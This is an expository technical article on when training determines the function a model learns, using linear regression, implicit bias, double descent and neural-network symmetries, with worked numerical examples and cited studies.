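# Under-, exactly- and over-parameterised neural networks: when does the training procedure determine the learned function?

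## What it means for training to determine a function

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters. A training procedure starts them at random values and adjusts them to make the outputs match a set of examples, the training data. A network with few parameters may never match the examples perfectly. If the network has very many parameters, countless settings of them match the examples equally well, and those settings can give different outputs on other inputs. The function the network learns may then depend on the examples, the training method, or chance.

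### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network does its arithmetic in small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. This function is often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) shows a beginner's network with three inputs, seven hidden units and three outputs, which already has 52 parameters (42 weights and 10 biases). The learned function is the map from inputs to outputs that a trained network computes, as distinct from the parameter values that produce it.

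The training loss measures how far a model's outputs are from their targets, often as the average squared error. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) gives the update rule for a linear model. For each parameter, a step multiplies the error (prediction minus target) by the input which that parameter multiplies, averages this product over a small batch of examples, and subtracts the learning rate times the average from the parameter. The batches come from a shuffled dataset, so the order of the data affects the path that the parameters take.

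The other source of chance is the initialisation, the values from which the parameters start. These values are random because if all hidden units in a layer started out identical, they would receive identical updates and stay identical. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a single number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Changing the seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the batches, as *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) states for its own experiments. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), however, the seed controlled the initial weights but not the shuffling, so all the runs in a group saw the data in the same order and the reported spread between seeds excluded variation from data order. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) notes that the scheduling of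 work on graphics processors adds variation that the seed does not control.

The recipe is everything an engineer chooses before training: the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate, the distribution of initial weights, any penalty on large weights, and the stopping rule. A run is one execution of the recipe, with its own initial weights, data order and hardware noise.

### A line through three points, two points and one

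A straight line, y = a + bx, is about the simplest model one can train. It has two parameters, the intercept a and the slope b. No straight line passes through all three of the points (1, 2), (2, 8) and (3, 8), so the loss on them cannot reach zero. But exactly one line has the smallest squared error, y = 3x, which misses the points by 1, 2 and 1. A model with too few parameters to fit every point, like this one, is under-parameterised.

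If we remove the middle point, exactly one line, y = 3x − 1, passes through the other two. The model is now exactly parameterised, meaning that it has just enough parameters to bring the loss to zero. If we also remove (3, 8), the only remaining condition is a + b = 2. Infinitely many lines satisfy it, including y = 2, y = 1 + x, y = 2x and y = 50 − 48x, so the model is over-parameterised. The parameter settings that fit the data perfectly form the zero-loss set, which is empty with three points, a single pair (a, b) with two, and a line in the (a, b) plane with one.

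The model had two parameters throughout and only the data changed, so "over-parameterised" describes a model together with a dataset. Usage varies when there are as many parameters as data points. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (2026) calls a linear model under-parameterised in this case, because the solution is unique, as it is when there are fewer parameters than data points. That is true, but the fit is perfect only when the numbers are equal. If the data stay fixed and the model grows instead, the interpolation threshold is the model size at which training first reaches zero loss.

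### What fixes the line

With three points, the data and the loss alone determine the learned line. Under squared error, gradient descent reaches y = 3x from any starting values, provided the steps are small enough and training runs to the end. Under absolute error, the best fit is instead y = 3x − 1, whose absolute errors add up to 3, compared with 4 for y = 3x. Some practical methods also behave this way. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* describes the effect of the seed as negligible for logistic regression and support vector machines, two older kinds of classifier, once the training set is fixed.

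With only the point (1, 2), infinitely many lines fit perfectly, so the data no longer determine the line, but the training procedure still can. By the update rule above, each parameter changes in proportion to the input it multiplies. The intercept always multiplies 1, and at this point the slope does too, so every step changes a and b by the same amount and a − b keeps its initial value. If both start at zero, they end at a = b = 1, so every run from that start gives y = 1 + x.

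That line is also the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the shortest parameter vector. Its a² + b² is 2, compared with 4 for either y = 2 or y = 2x. A recipe's implicit bias is a preference of this kind among equally good fits that arises without any explicit penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the same result for linear least squares in general. It treats optimisation (whether training reaches zero loss) as logically distinct from selection (which zero-loss point it reaches).

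An engineer can also build the preference into the training procedure explicitly. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a high-order polynomial fitted to points that lie on a straight line. Many such polynomials pass through every point, and most of them wiggle in between. If the training objective includes a penalty on the coefficients that grows steeply with their order, the fit settles on the straight line, because the points do not require any of the heavily penalised terms.

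If we keep the single point but draw the initial a and b at random, training determines the function only for an individual run, once the initial values are drawn. A run that starts from a = 3, b = 1 ends at y = 2, while one that starts from a = −1, b = 1 ends at y = 2x. Both have zero training loss, but at x = 10 the first line gives 2 and the second gives 20.

The recipe still matters because it fixes the distribution of the learned lines. If the initial a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the final slope averages 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.71, and predictions at an input x have a standard deviation of about 0.71 times the distance from x to 1. This spread between runs on the same data, called the run-to-run variance, is zero at the training point, 0.71 at x = 2 and about 6.4 at x = 10. If the initial values are a hundred times smaller, so is the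 spread, and for most purposes the recipe fixes the line again. The difference between a function fixed by the recipe and one fixed only by the run is therefore a matter of degree.

How many solutions exist, which of them a recipe tends to reach, and how closely two runs agree are separate questions. Runs can agree even when the zero-loss set is infinite. In the one-point example, the set was the same infinite line under both ways of starting, but the runs agreed perfectly in one case and differed in the other.

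### Different weights, same function

For a straight line, two different settings of the parameters always give two different functions. Neural networks lack this property. Take a network with one input x, two hidden ReLU units and no output bias:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1)

The first unit has incoming weight 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 2; the second has 1, −1 and −3. The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 2 at x = 1, and falls to 0 at x = 3. Swapping the two units, along with their weights and biases, changes the parameter list from (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −3) to (1, −1, −3, 1, 0, 2). The function stays the same because the sum has the same two terms in the other order.

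Rescaling works on one unit at a time. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes its contribution to 0.2·ReLU(10x). This equals 2·ReLU(x) for every x, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Any positive factor works in place of 10, so each hidden unit has a continuous family of equivalent settings. In the example, the network has six parameters but the function has only four degrees of freedom, which are the position of each bend and the change of slope there.

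The same operations apply in any layer of a deeper network. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) point out that swapping works for any activation function shared across the layer, while rescaling fails for smooth alternatives such as the sigmoid and tanh. They also prove that, within a broad class of well-behaved transformations, these two operations are the only ones that preserve a ReLU network's function at every setting of the parameters. Some particular settings also compute the same function as others that swapping and rescaling cannot reach. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the example of a unit with incoming weight 0, which outputs zero for every input whether its bias is 0 or −1.

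All of these settings give the same outputs on every possible input, but a much larger collection agrees only on the training data. Suppose the examples for the two-unit network all lie at or below x = 1. The second unit then outputs zero for all of them, so its outgoing weight could be −3 or 3,000 without changing the loss, although the network's outputs beyond x = 1 would differ. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) measured this kind of freedom in networks with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on images of handwritten digits. They changed one layer at a time and looked at the outputs on 10,000 training images. Late in training, between 16 and 64 per cent of the dimensions of the second and third layers had no effect on those outputs, as long as no hidden unit switched on or off. A network's zero-loss set therefore contains many settings that compute the same function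 and also many different functions, and its size alone does not reveal the proportions.

### Comparing two trained networks

The most direct comparison is the distance between the two networks' we

 vectors, but the symmetries make it nearly useless by itself. The two-unit network and its swapped copy compute the same function, yet their parameter vectors are 7.2 apart, although each has length 4. Rescaling can make this distance arbitrarily large. It can also bring the weights of networks that compute different functions close together. If rescaling reduces the first unit's outgoing weight to 0.002, a change of 0.002 is enough to remove the unit's contribution to the function. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) notes that networks trained on the same data from different starting weights end up far apart in parameter space while expressing similar functions, and that matching up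 their units may remove some of this distance.

Comparing behaviour avoids the problem, but comparing accuracy alone is too coarse. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on a range of tasks with five seeds each. One task, with two possible answers, was to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Average accuracy was 68.4 per cent, and a pair of runs gave the same answer to 79 per cent of the questions on average, so changing the seed changed about one answer in five.

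Counting the inputs on which two models give different answers detects this. But the models' accuracy limits the count, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, their survey of such measures. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree on at most 10 per cent of inputs, however differently they fail. Chance also inflates agreement. Two models that each answer "no" nine times in ten, independently of one another, agree on 82 per cent of questions. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, rescales agreement so that the chance level is zero, and these two models would score zero. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) uses a related correction when comparing a model's answers across languages, because high accuracy leaves little room for disagreement.

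Counting how often two models' answers match also ignores how confident the models are. Most classifiers and all common language models give a probability for each possible output, so one can compare their distributions directly. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the sum, over all outputs, of P's probability times the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Suppose one model gives two options 51 and 49 per cent and another gives them 49 and 51. Their top answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0008. If the second model instead gave the options 99 and 1 per cent, the top answers would match, but the divergence from the second model to the first would be 0.62. The KL divergence depends on which model comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with the average of the two.

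Two models that spread their probability almost evenly will have similar output distributions, though, whether or not they have learned anything in common. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) found that models trained on DNA seemed to agree with one another about as well as models trained on text. When the comparison kept only the most probable outputs, the distance between the DNA models grew, while the distance between the text models barely changed. Correlating two models' predictions can also mislead. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two untrained models with nearly uniform outputs have a correlation near zero although their distributions almost coincide, while two models that rank words identically but differ in how strongly they favour the common ones have a correlation near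 one.

Every measure of behaviour also depends on the inputs used. The randomly started lines agreed perfectly at x = 1 but differed widely at x = 10. Networks can also agree on some inputs and differ on others. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks that all classified familiar strings of parentheses with at least 99 per cent accuracy but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

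## Linear regression, where the three regimes are exact

Linear regression extends the straight line to any number of inputs. Its predictions are linear in its parameters, so one can prove where training ends for any dataset, which nobody can do for neural networks in general. It also reproduces effects that people associate with deep learning. Wilson, for example, uses a simple linear model to show double descent, in which test error rises to a peak and then falls again as models grow.

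Suppose there are n data points, each with p input numbers, called features, and a target. The model multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds the results, so it has p parameters. Let X be the table of inputs, with one row per data point and one column per feature, let w be the list of weights, and let y be the list of targets. The predictions are Xw, and the training loss is half the sum of the squared entries of y − Xw. The line y = a + bx is the case p = 2 in which the first feature always equals 1.

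### How many solutions there are

The count depends on X having full rank. If p is at most n, this means that no column is a weighted sum of the others, so no feature is redundant on the training data. If p is at least n, it means that no row is a weighted sum of the others. X has full rank with probability one when the inputs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as the Gaussian.

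When p < n, the model's possible prediction vectors form a p-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of targets. Noisy targets almost never lie in that subspace, so the loss almost never reaches zero. But the subspace contains exactly one point closest to y, and because X has full rank, exactly one w produces it. Setting the gradient of the loss to zero gives XᵀXw = Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is the transpose of X. Full rank also makes XᵀX invertible, so the best fit is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

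When p equals n, X itself has an inverse. The only solution is w = X⁻¹y, and it fits every target perfectly.

When p is above n, perfect fits exist, and adding any vector z with Xz = 0 to one of them gives another. The vectors z that satisfy this equation form the null space of X, which has p − n dimensions. The zero-loss set is therefore a line when p = n + 1, and a flat 900-dimensional space when n = 100 and p = 1,000.

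Comparing p with n is not enough to identify the regime without the rank assumption. If two features are identical on all the training data, only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so there are infinitely many best fits even when p is far below n. If the same input appears twice with different targets, no perfect fit exists however large p is.

### Where gradient descent ends

With learning rate α, each step of gradient descent is

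w(k+1) = w(k) + αXᵀ(y − Xw(k)).

Started at w₀, and with a small enough α, it converges to

w₀ + X⁺(y − Xw₀).

Here X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. Under the rank assumption, it equals (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ when p ≤ n and Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ when p ≥ n. When p = n, both formulas equal the ordinary inverse X⁻¹.

The proof uses the singular value decomposition. For any matrix X, this gives perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂, … in the space of weights, perpendicular unit vectors u₁, u₂, … in the space of targets, and positive numbers s₁, s₂, …, called singular values, such that Xvᵢ = sᵢuᵢ and Xᵀuᵢ = sᵢvᵢ. Moving the weights one unit along vᵢ therefore moves the training predictions sᵢ units along uᵢ, while moving them perpendicular to every vᵢ leaves the training predictions unchanged. The pseudo-inverse maps each uᵢ to vᵢ/sᵢ and anything perpendicular to all the uᵢ to zero.

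Now follow a single direction v with singular value s. Let e be the component of the initial error, y − Xw₀, along the matching u, and let c(k) be how far the weights have moved along v after k steps. The update becomes

c(k+1) = c(k) + αs(e − s·c(k)).

This movement stops only at c = e/s, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 1 − αs². The distance shrinks to zero in every such direction if α is positive and less than 2 divided by the square of the largest singular value. The gradient is zero in directions perpendicular to every vᵢ, so the weights never change in those directions. The total movement is the sum of the vectors (e/s)v, which equals X⁺(y − Xw₀).

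The endpoint equals X⁺y + (w₀ − X⁺Xw₀). The first term depends only on the data. The second is the part of the initial weights that is perpendicular to every training input. When p is at most n, this part is zero, so all initial weights lead to the same final weights. When p is above n, training never changes this part, however long it lasts. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) gives the same decomposition and notes that varying the initial weights yields every perfect fit. The simplest way to reach a particular perfect fit is to start there, since the gradient is then zero.

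When p is above n, the endpoint is also the perfect fit nearest to the start. Training moves the weights only along directions in the span of the training inputs. Any other perfect fit differs from the endpoint by a null-space vector, which is perpendicular to that span, so by Pythagoras's theorem that fit is farther from the start. If the weights start at zero, the endpoint is the minimum-norm solution.

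The order of the data does not affect the result of over-parameterised linear regression. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) shows that training on one example at a time, with a small enough learning rate, also ends at the perfect fit nearest to the start. Each update adds a multiple of one training input, so the change in the weights stays in the span of the training inputs. Below the threshold, the individual errors cannot all be zero, so updates with a constant learning rate keep moving the weights around the best fit, and the order of the data has a small effect on them until the learning rate falls to zero.

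An explicit penalty on large weights also removes the influence of the starting weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves that with a small penalty λ on the squared length of w, gradient descent converges from any start to a point whose distance from the minimum-norm solution is at most proportional to λ. A weak penalty removes the influence of the starting weights slowly, because only the penalty moves the weights in the null space.

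### One equation, three answers

Take a single data point with input (1, 2) and target 5. A perfect fit is any pair of weights with

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so each step changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. Weights that start at (0, 0) move in that direction until they satisfy the equation at (1, 2). Weights that start at (3, 0) give a prediction of 3, which leaves an error of 2. The pseudo-inverse of the row (1, 2) is the column (1, 2) divided by 5, so these weights move by 2 × (0.2, 0.4) = (0.4, 0.8) and end at (3.4, 0.8).

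The step size can also matter if it differs between parameters. Suppose the step size for w₁ is four times that for w₂. Each step then moves the weights along (4 × 1, 1 × 2), so w₁ changes twice as fast as w₂, and a run from zero ends at (2.5, 1.25). *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the general formula. If a fixed positive definite matrix P multiplies the gradient, a run from zero ends at PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y. In the example, P has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the endpoint minimises w₁²/4 + w₂² among perfect fits, instead of the w₁² + w₂² that equal step sizes would minimise. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, leaves the endpoint unchanged.

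| Start | Step sizes | Final weights | Prediction at (1, 2) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | equal | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | equal | (3.4, 0.8) | 5 | 3.4 |
| (0, 0) | 4 to 1 | (2.5, 1.25) | 5 | 2.5 |

The new input (1, 0) is the sum of (0.2, 0.4), which is a fifth of the training input, and (0.8, −0.4), which is perpendicular to it. Any perfect fit must give 1 on the first part. The data don't constrain the output on the second part, where the three results give 0, 2.4 and 1.5. At (2, 4), which has no perpendicular part, all three predict 10.

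The minimum-norm answer need not be the right one. If the true weights are (1, 2), its prediction of 1 at (1, 0) is exact. If they are (5, 0), the correct answer is 5 and the minimum-norm prediction is the worst of the three. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object on these grounds to explanations of deep learning that treat low norm as a kind of simplicity. They argue that no theorem connects low norm by itself to good predictions, so the connection is a substantive assumption about the problem.

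A different start can do better. In simulations with 20 data points and 60 features, *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* gave one feature an initial weight estimated from the data and set the rest to zero. When that feature was important, the final fit had less systematic error than the minimum-norm solution. The best step sizes also depend on the problem. Amari and colleagues proved that matching them to the inverse covariance of the inputs gives the lowest sensitivity to label noise among fixed choices of P. Equal step sizes give less systematic error when the true weights have no preferred direction.

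When p is at most n, the starting point and P affect only the path and speed of training, because the loss has only one minimiser.

### A unique fit can be unstable

With p = n = 2, the only line that fits the points (1, 2) and (1.01, 2) is y = 2. If noise raises the second target to 2.1, the only fit becomes y = 10x − 8, and the prediction at x = 10 jumps from 2 to 92. If the second point were at x = 3 instead, the same noise would move that prediction only to 2.45.

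The difference comes from the pseudo-inverse X⁺. Noise in the targets changes the final weights by X⁺ times the noise, which divides each component of the noise by a singular value of X. The two nearby points give a singular value of about 0.005, so noise in that direction is amplified 200-fold. For a given set of targets, every converged run learns the same function, but a second set of measurements at the same inputs could produce a very different one.

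For Gaussian inputs one can calculate the average effect exactly. Suppose all features are independent standard normal variables and the labels carry independent noise. The variance that this noise causes in the prediction at a new input, in units of the noise variance and averaged over inputs, is

p/(n − p − 1) when p is at most n − 2,

n/(p − n − 1) when p is at least n + 2,

and infinite in between. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove both cases for minimum-norm least squares and credit the first to Breiman and Freedman.

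The formula above the threshold can be derived geometrically. The variance is the average sum of 1/s² over all singular values, which equals the average sum of the n diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry is 1/d², where d is the distance from one training input to the span of the other n − 1. Only the p − n + 1 dimensions orthogonal to that span contribute to d, so d² is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard normal variables, and the average of 1/d² is 1/(p − n − 1). The n terms therefore add up to n/(p − n − 1). Below the threshold, the same argument applies to the columns of X, with n and p exchanged. Near p = n, each input lies close to the span of the others, so the weights must be very large to fit the part of its target that the other data points do not account for.

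The table gives the variance for n = 100. Its last column gives the average share of the initial weights' squared length that survives full training. The training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction n/p of any fixed vector's squared length, so the surviving share above the threshold is 1 − n/p.

| p | Solutions | Variance from label noise | Share of the start that survives |
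|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one best fit | 1.02 | 0 |
| 95 | one best fit | 23.75 | 0 |
| 98 | one best fit | 98 | 0 |
| 102 | infinitely many perfect fits | 100 | 2% |
| 105 | infinitely many perfect fits | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | infinitely many perfect fits | 1.01 | 50% |
| 1,000 | infinitely many perfect fits | 0.11 | 90% |

Whether the solution is unique does not determine how sensitive it is to label noise. With 98 parameters there is one solution, and label noise gives its predictions a variance 98 times that of the noise. With 1,000 parameters the zero-loss set has 900 dimensions, yet a recipe that starts at zero gives nearly the same function whatever the noise. The models with 50 and 200 parameters are almost equally sensitive to noise, although the data alone determine the solution only for the first. At p = 99, 100 and 101 the prediction variance averaged over datasets is infinite because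 a few datasets give enormous values, though the variance for any particular dataset is finite.

The minimum-norm solution can have low variance and still be inaccurate, because it lacks the part of the true weights that is perpendicular to the training inputs. At p = 1,000, that part is on average 90 per cent of their squared length. Whether extra features help therefore depends on what they contribute. Belkin and colleagues consider 40 data points and 100 relevant features, with true weights of squared length 1 and noise variance 0.04. If features enter the model in random order, its expected squared error is lowest with all 100, at 0.67, compared with 1.04 for always predicting zero. Features left out of the model act as noise, which raises the error peak near p = 40. If the most useful features come first, the best model has fewer than 40 parameters.

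The peak was known in linear models decades before it was called double descent, as *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) documents, and it also appears in neural networks. The exact formulas hold less generally than the peak does. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) describes independent Gaussian features as an assumption made for clarity, since such features are often of little practical use. Below the threshold, the formula also holds for correlated Gaussian features. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* tested 10,000 random correlation patterns above the threshold, with 20 data points and up to 100 features. In 98.4 per cent of cases, adding a feature did not increase the variance.

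### Training for a finite time

Training stops after a finite number of steps, which matters a great deal near the threshold. Each step with learning rate α multiplies the remaining error along a direction with singular value s by 1 − αs². If α is small, the product of these factors after k steps is close to exp(−s²t), where t = αk is the total training time. The difference between two runs on the same data shrinks in the same way, because the targets cancel when we subtract one run's update from the other's. The starting weights therefore stop mattering almost at once along directions with large singular values, but continue to matter for a long time along directions with small ones.

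The points (1, 2) and (1.01, 2) give an extreme case. Suppose we train with a learning rate of 0.25 from two starts, a = 3, b = 1 and a = −1, b = 1. After 10,000 steps the first run predicts 1.98 at x = 10, close to the exact fit's 2. The second run predicts 18.9, although it matches both training targets to within 0.01. Its error along the direction with the small singular value has shrunk by only 6 per cent, and the run needs about 465,000 steps to bring the prediction at x = 10 within 1 of the correct value. In theory the data determine this line completely, but if training stops at an error of 0.01, the start determines which line is learned.

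*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) works out how common small singular values are in large Gaussian datasets. The nonzero squared singular values lie roughly between (√n − √p)² and (√n + √p)². Suppose n = 100 and the learning rate is 1 divided by the largest squared singular value. The slowest-shrinking error then takes about 34 steps to fall to 37 per cent of its initial size when p is 50 or 200, and about 4 steps when p is 1,000. At p = 100, where the lower limit is zero, it typically takes tens of thousands of steps.

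The influence of the initial weights decays most slowly in the directions where noise does the most damage. In Advani and Saxe's solution, this influence decays as exp(−s²t) along each direction, while the noise contribution grows towards noise/s in proportion to 1 − exp(−s²t). Near the threshold, the learned function depends on the initial weights if training stops early and on the noise if it continues. Stopping early is the better choice when the initial weights are small, because they then contribute little.

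They also calculated how much the initial weights still affect test error under optimal regularisation, using an optimal weight penalty as a close approximation to optimal early stopping. With little label noise and more data points than parameters, the size of the initial weights does not affect test error. With fewer data points than parameters, the error grows linearly with the variance of the initial weights. When the two numbers are equal, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is proportional to the square root of the sum of the initial weights' variance and the true weights' variance. Raising the initial variance from zero to three times that of the true weights therefore doubles this excess error.

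Unfinished training can produce the error peak even with noise-free labels. In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) ran gradient descent from random starts on 20 noise-free data points with up to 100 features, and test error peaked near p = 20. Fully converged training would not produce this peak. Without noise or missing features, it recovers the true weights exactly up to p = n, and beyond that its error from a zero start rises smoothly with the unlearned share of the true weights. Kuzborskij and colleagues attribute the peak to the smallest non-zero singular value, which dips near the threshold and leaves training unfinished there.

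The effect of the initialisation therefore varies with p differently depending on whether training stops after a fixed, finite time or runs to full convergence. After a finite time, the effect is large on both sides of p = n, because both have small singular values. After full convergence, it is exactly zero up to p = n. Beyond that, the share of the initialisation that remains grows from 2 per cent at p = 102 to 90 per cent at p = 1,000.

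How much two converged runs disagree depends on the scale of the initial weights and the inputs. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), the initial weights have variance 1/p, so the run-to-run variance at a new input is 1/p times the squared length of the part of the input perpendicular to the training data. If every feature has variance 1, the input's squared length grows like p, and the average run-to-run variance rises from 0.02 at p = 102 to 0.9 at p = 1,000. But if new inputs keep a length of 1 as p grows, the average variance peaks at 0.0025 when p = 200 and falls to 0.0009 at p = 1,000, even though more of the initialisation survives training.

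## What places a neural network in one regime or another

In linear regression with full-rank data, comparing the number of parameters with the number of data points identifies the regime. For a neural network, the same comparison gives only a rough guess, because whether training reaches zero loss also depends on the labels, the optimiser and the training time. However, the linear analysis still gives the dimension of the zero-loss set when that set is not empty.

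### The dimension of the zero-loss set

An over-parameterised linear model has a zero-loss set of p − n dimensions because each of the n examples imposes one equation on the p weights. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that the zero-loss set has the same dimension for a neural network with one output and more parameters than examples. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, generalises this to b outputs, where each example imposes b equations and the dimension is p − bn.

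The theorem requires distinct training inputs and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because of its bend at zero. The data must also be generic, because the count can fail for special targets, though an arbitrarily small change to the targets restores it. Even under these conditions, the theorem allows the zero-loss set to be empty or to consist of several disconnected pieces. The set is usually curved, unlike the flat zero-loss set of a linear model.

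The proof uses the map from a parameter setting to the list of its errors on the training data. The zero-loss set consists of the settings that this map sends to a list of zeros. If small changes in the parameters can move all the errors independently, requiring each error to be zero reduces the set's dimension by exactly one. For smooth maps, Sard's theorem guarantees that this independence fails only for a negligible share of error lists. If the list of zeros is one of them, shifting the targets slightly restores independence.

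A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 tanh units and one output has 1,201 parameters: 1,000 incoming weights, 100 hidden biases, 100 outgoing weights and one output bias. With 200 examples, the zero-loss set has 1,201 − 200 = 1,001 dimensions. If the network has ten outputs instead, it has 2,110 parameters, but the same 200 examples impose 2,000 equations, so the zero-loss set has only 110 dimensions.

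Cooper's proof that perfect fits exist covers only networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples, and 100 units are too few for that. For the one-output network, a different argument works for almost any inputs. It starts with the hidden units in 50 pairs. The two units in each pair have the same incoming weights and bias but opposite outgoing weights, so they cancel, and with a zero output bias the network outputs zero everywhere. Small changes to the incoming weights and biases can still move the outputs in 550 ways (11 for each pair), which is enough to move all 200 training outputs independently. The network can therefore match any sufficiently small targets, and multiplying the outgoing weights and output bias by a constant extends this to targets of any size.

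With tanh units, typically all 1,001 dimensions change the function. Swapping two units preserves the function, as does reversing the signs of all the weights and the bias attached to one unit, but these are jumps between separate settings, so they don't reduce the number of dimensions that change the function. With ReLU units, the rescaling described earlier gives each of the 100 hidden units one continuous direction that leaves the function unchanged. The same count holds around a typical perfect fit, where no training example lies exactly on a unit's bend, so 901 of the 1,001 dimensions change the function. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, measured the number of parameters that affect the output in well-initialised ReLU networks whose layers all had the same width, and found that it equalled the total number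 of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

Symmetry therefore accounts for little of the freedom in this example. Almost all of it is freedom to produce different outputs on new inputs while fitting the training data perfectly.

### Why the parameter count is only a first guess

Suppose we replace the tanh units with linear units, which output their totals unchanged. The network still has 1,201 parameters, but it can only compute a constant plus a weighted sum of its 10 inputs, which has 11 degrees of freedom. It can fit 200 examples only if their targets follow such a rule, in which case it can fit any number of examples that follow it. Changing the units or the targets leaves the parameter count the same, so the regime also depends on redundancy in the architecture and on the targets.

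Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, introduced a measure that takes these influences into account. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of examples for which its expected training error stays within a chosen tolerance ε:

EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }.

Effective model complexity is the largest dataset size n at which a training procedure reaches close to zero training error, averaged over random datasets of size n from a given source. It depends on the whole training procedure and the data source, so changing the optimiser or the labels can change it even when the network stays the same. In practice, a network is over-parameterised if its dataset is much smaller than this size and under-parameterised if its dataset is much larger. Nakkiran and colleagues used the measure to describe where test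 error peaks.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, directly measured how many training examples a network can fit. They trained a network on a small sample, and if it classified every example correctly, they started again from new random weights with a larger sample. When a network failed, they tried three more seeds before accepting the failure. They also checked that each run had ended at a minimum of the loss, so that they would not mistake unfinished training for a lack of capacity. Real datasets were too small for some of these tests, so they generated 20 million artificial images in ten classes.

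The networks usually fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. With random labels, the number of examples they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count, but by less than the one example per parameter that a linear model can fit. With correct labels, they fitted many more. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, fitted more correctly labelled images than they had parameters, but ordinary fully connected networks did not.

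The number of examples a network could fit also depended on its training procedure and activation function. Gradient descent on small batches fitted more correctly labelled images than gradient descent on the full dataset, but this advantage disappeared with random labels. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of examples a network could fit. Networks with ReLU units could fit more examples than those with tanh units, even in runs where both had reached a minimum.

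Such measurements require many training runs for each network and a dataset larger than it can fit. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) object that effective model complexity is often impossible to calculate in practice, especially for over-parameterised models. But to place a particular network and dataset in a regime, one only needs to train the network and check whether it fits the data.

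Training time also shifts the threshold, because most training runs stop long before anyone can be sure they have reached a minimum. Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, measured how many passes over the data a network needed before it began to generalise. They found that enlarging a network had nearly the same effect as training it proportionally longer. They took a network's effective size to be the cube root of its parameter count, so doubling the training time would be equivalent to having eight times as many parameters. That ratio is uncertain, because the cube root rests on a heuristic argument, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues instead found that the number of examples a network could fit grew linearly with its parameters. The equivalence also did not hold under Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts the step size for each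 parameter.

Label noise makes fitting slower. In the experiments in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), fully connected networks took a median of 18 passes over the data to fit clean labels, but between 113 and 122 to fit partly corrupted ones. A training procedure that stops after 50 passes would typically put the same network above the threshold with clean labels and below it with partly corrupted ones.

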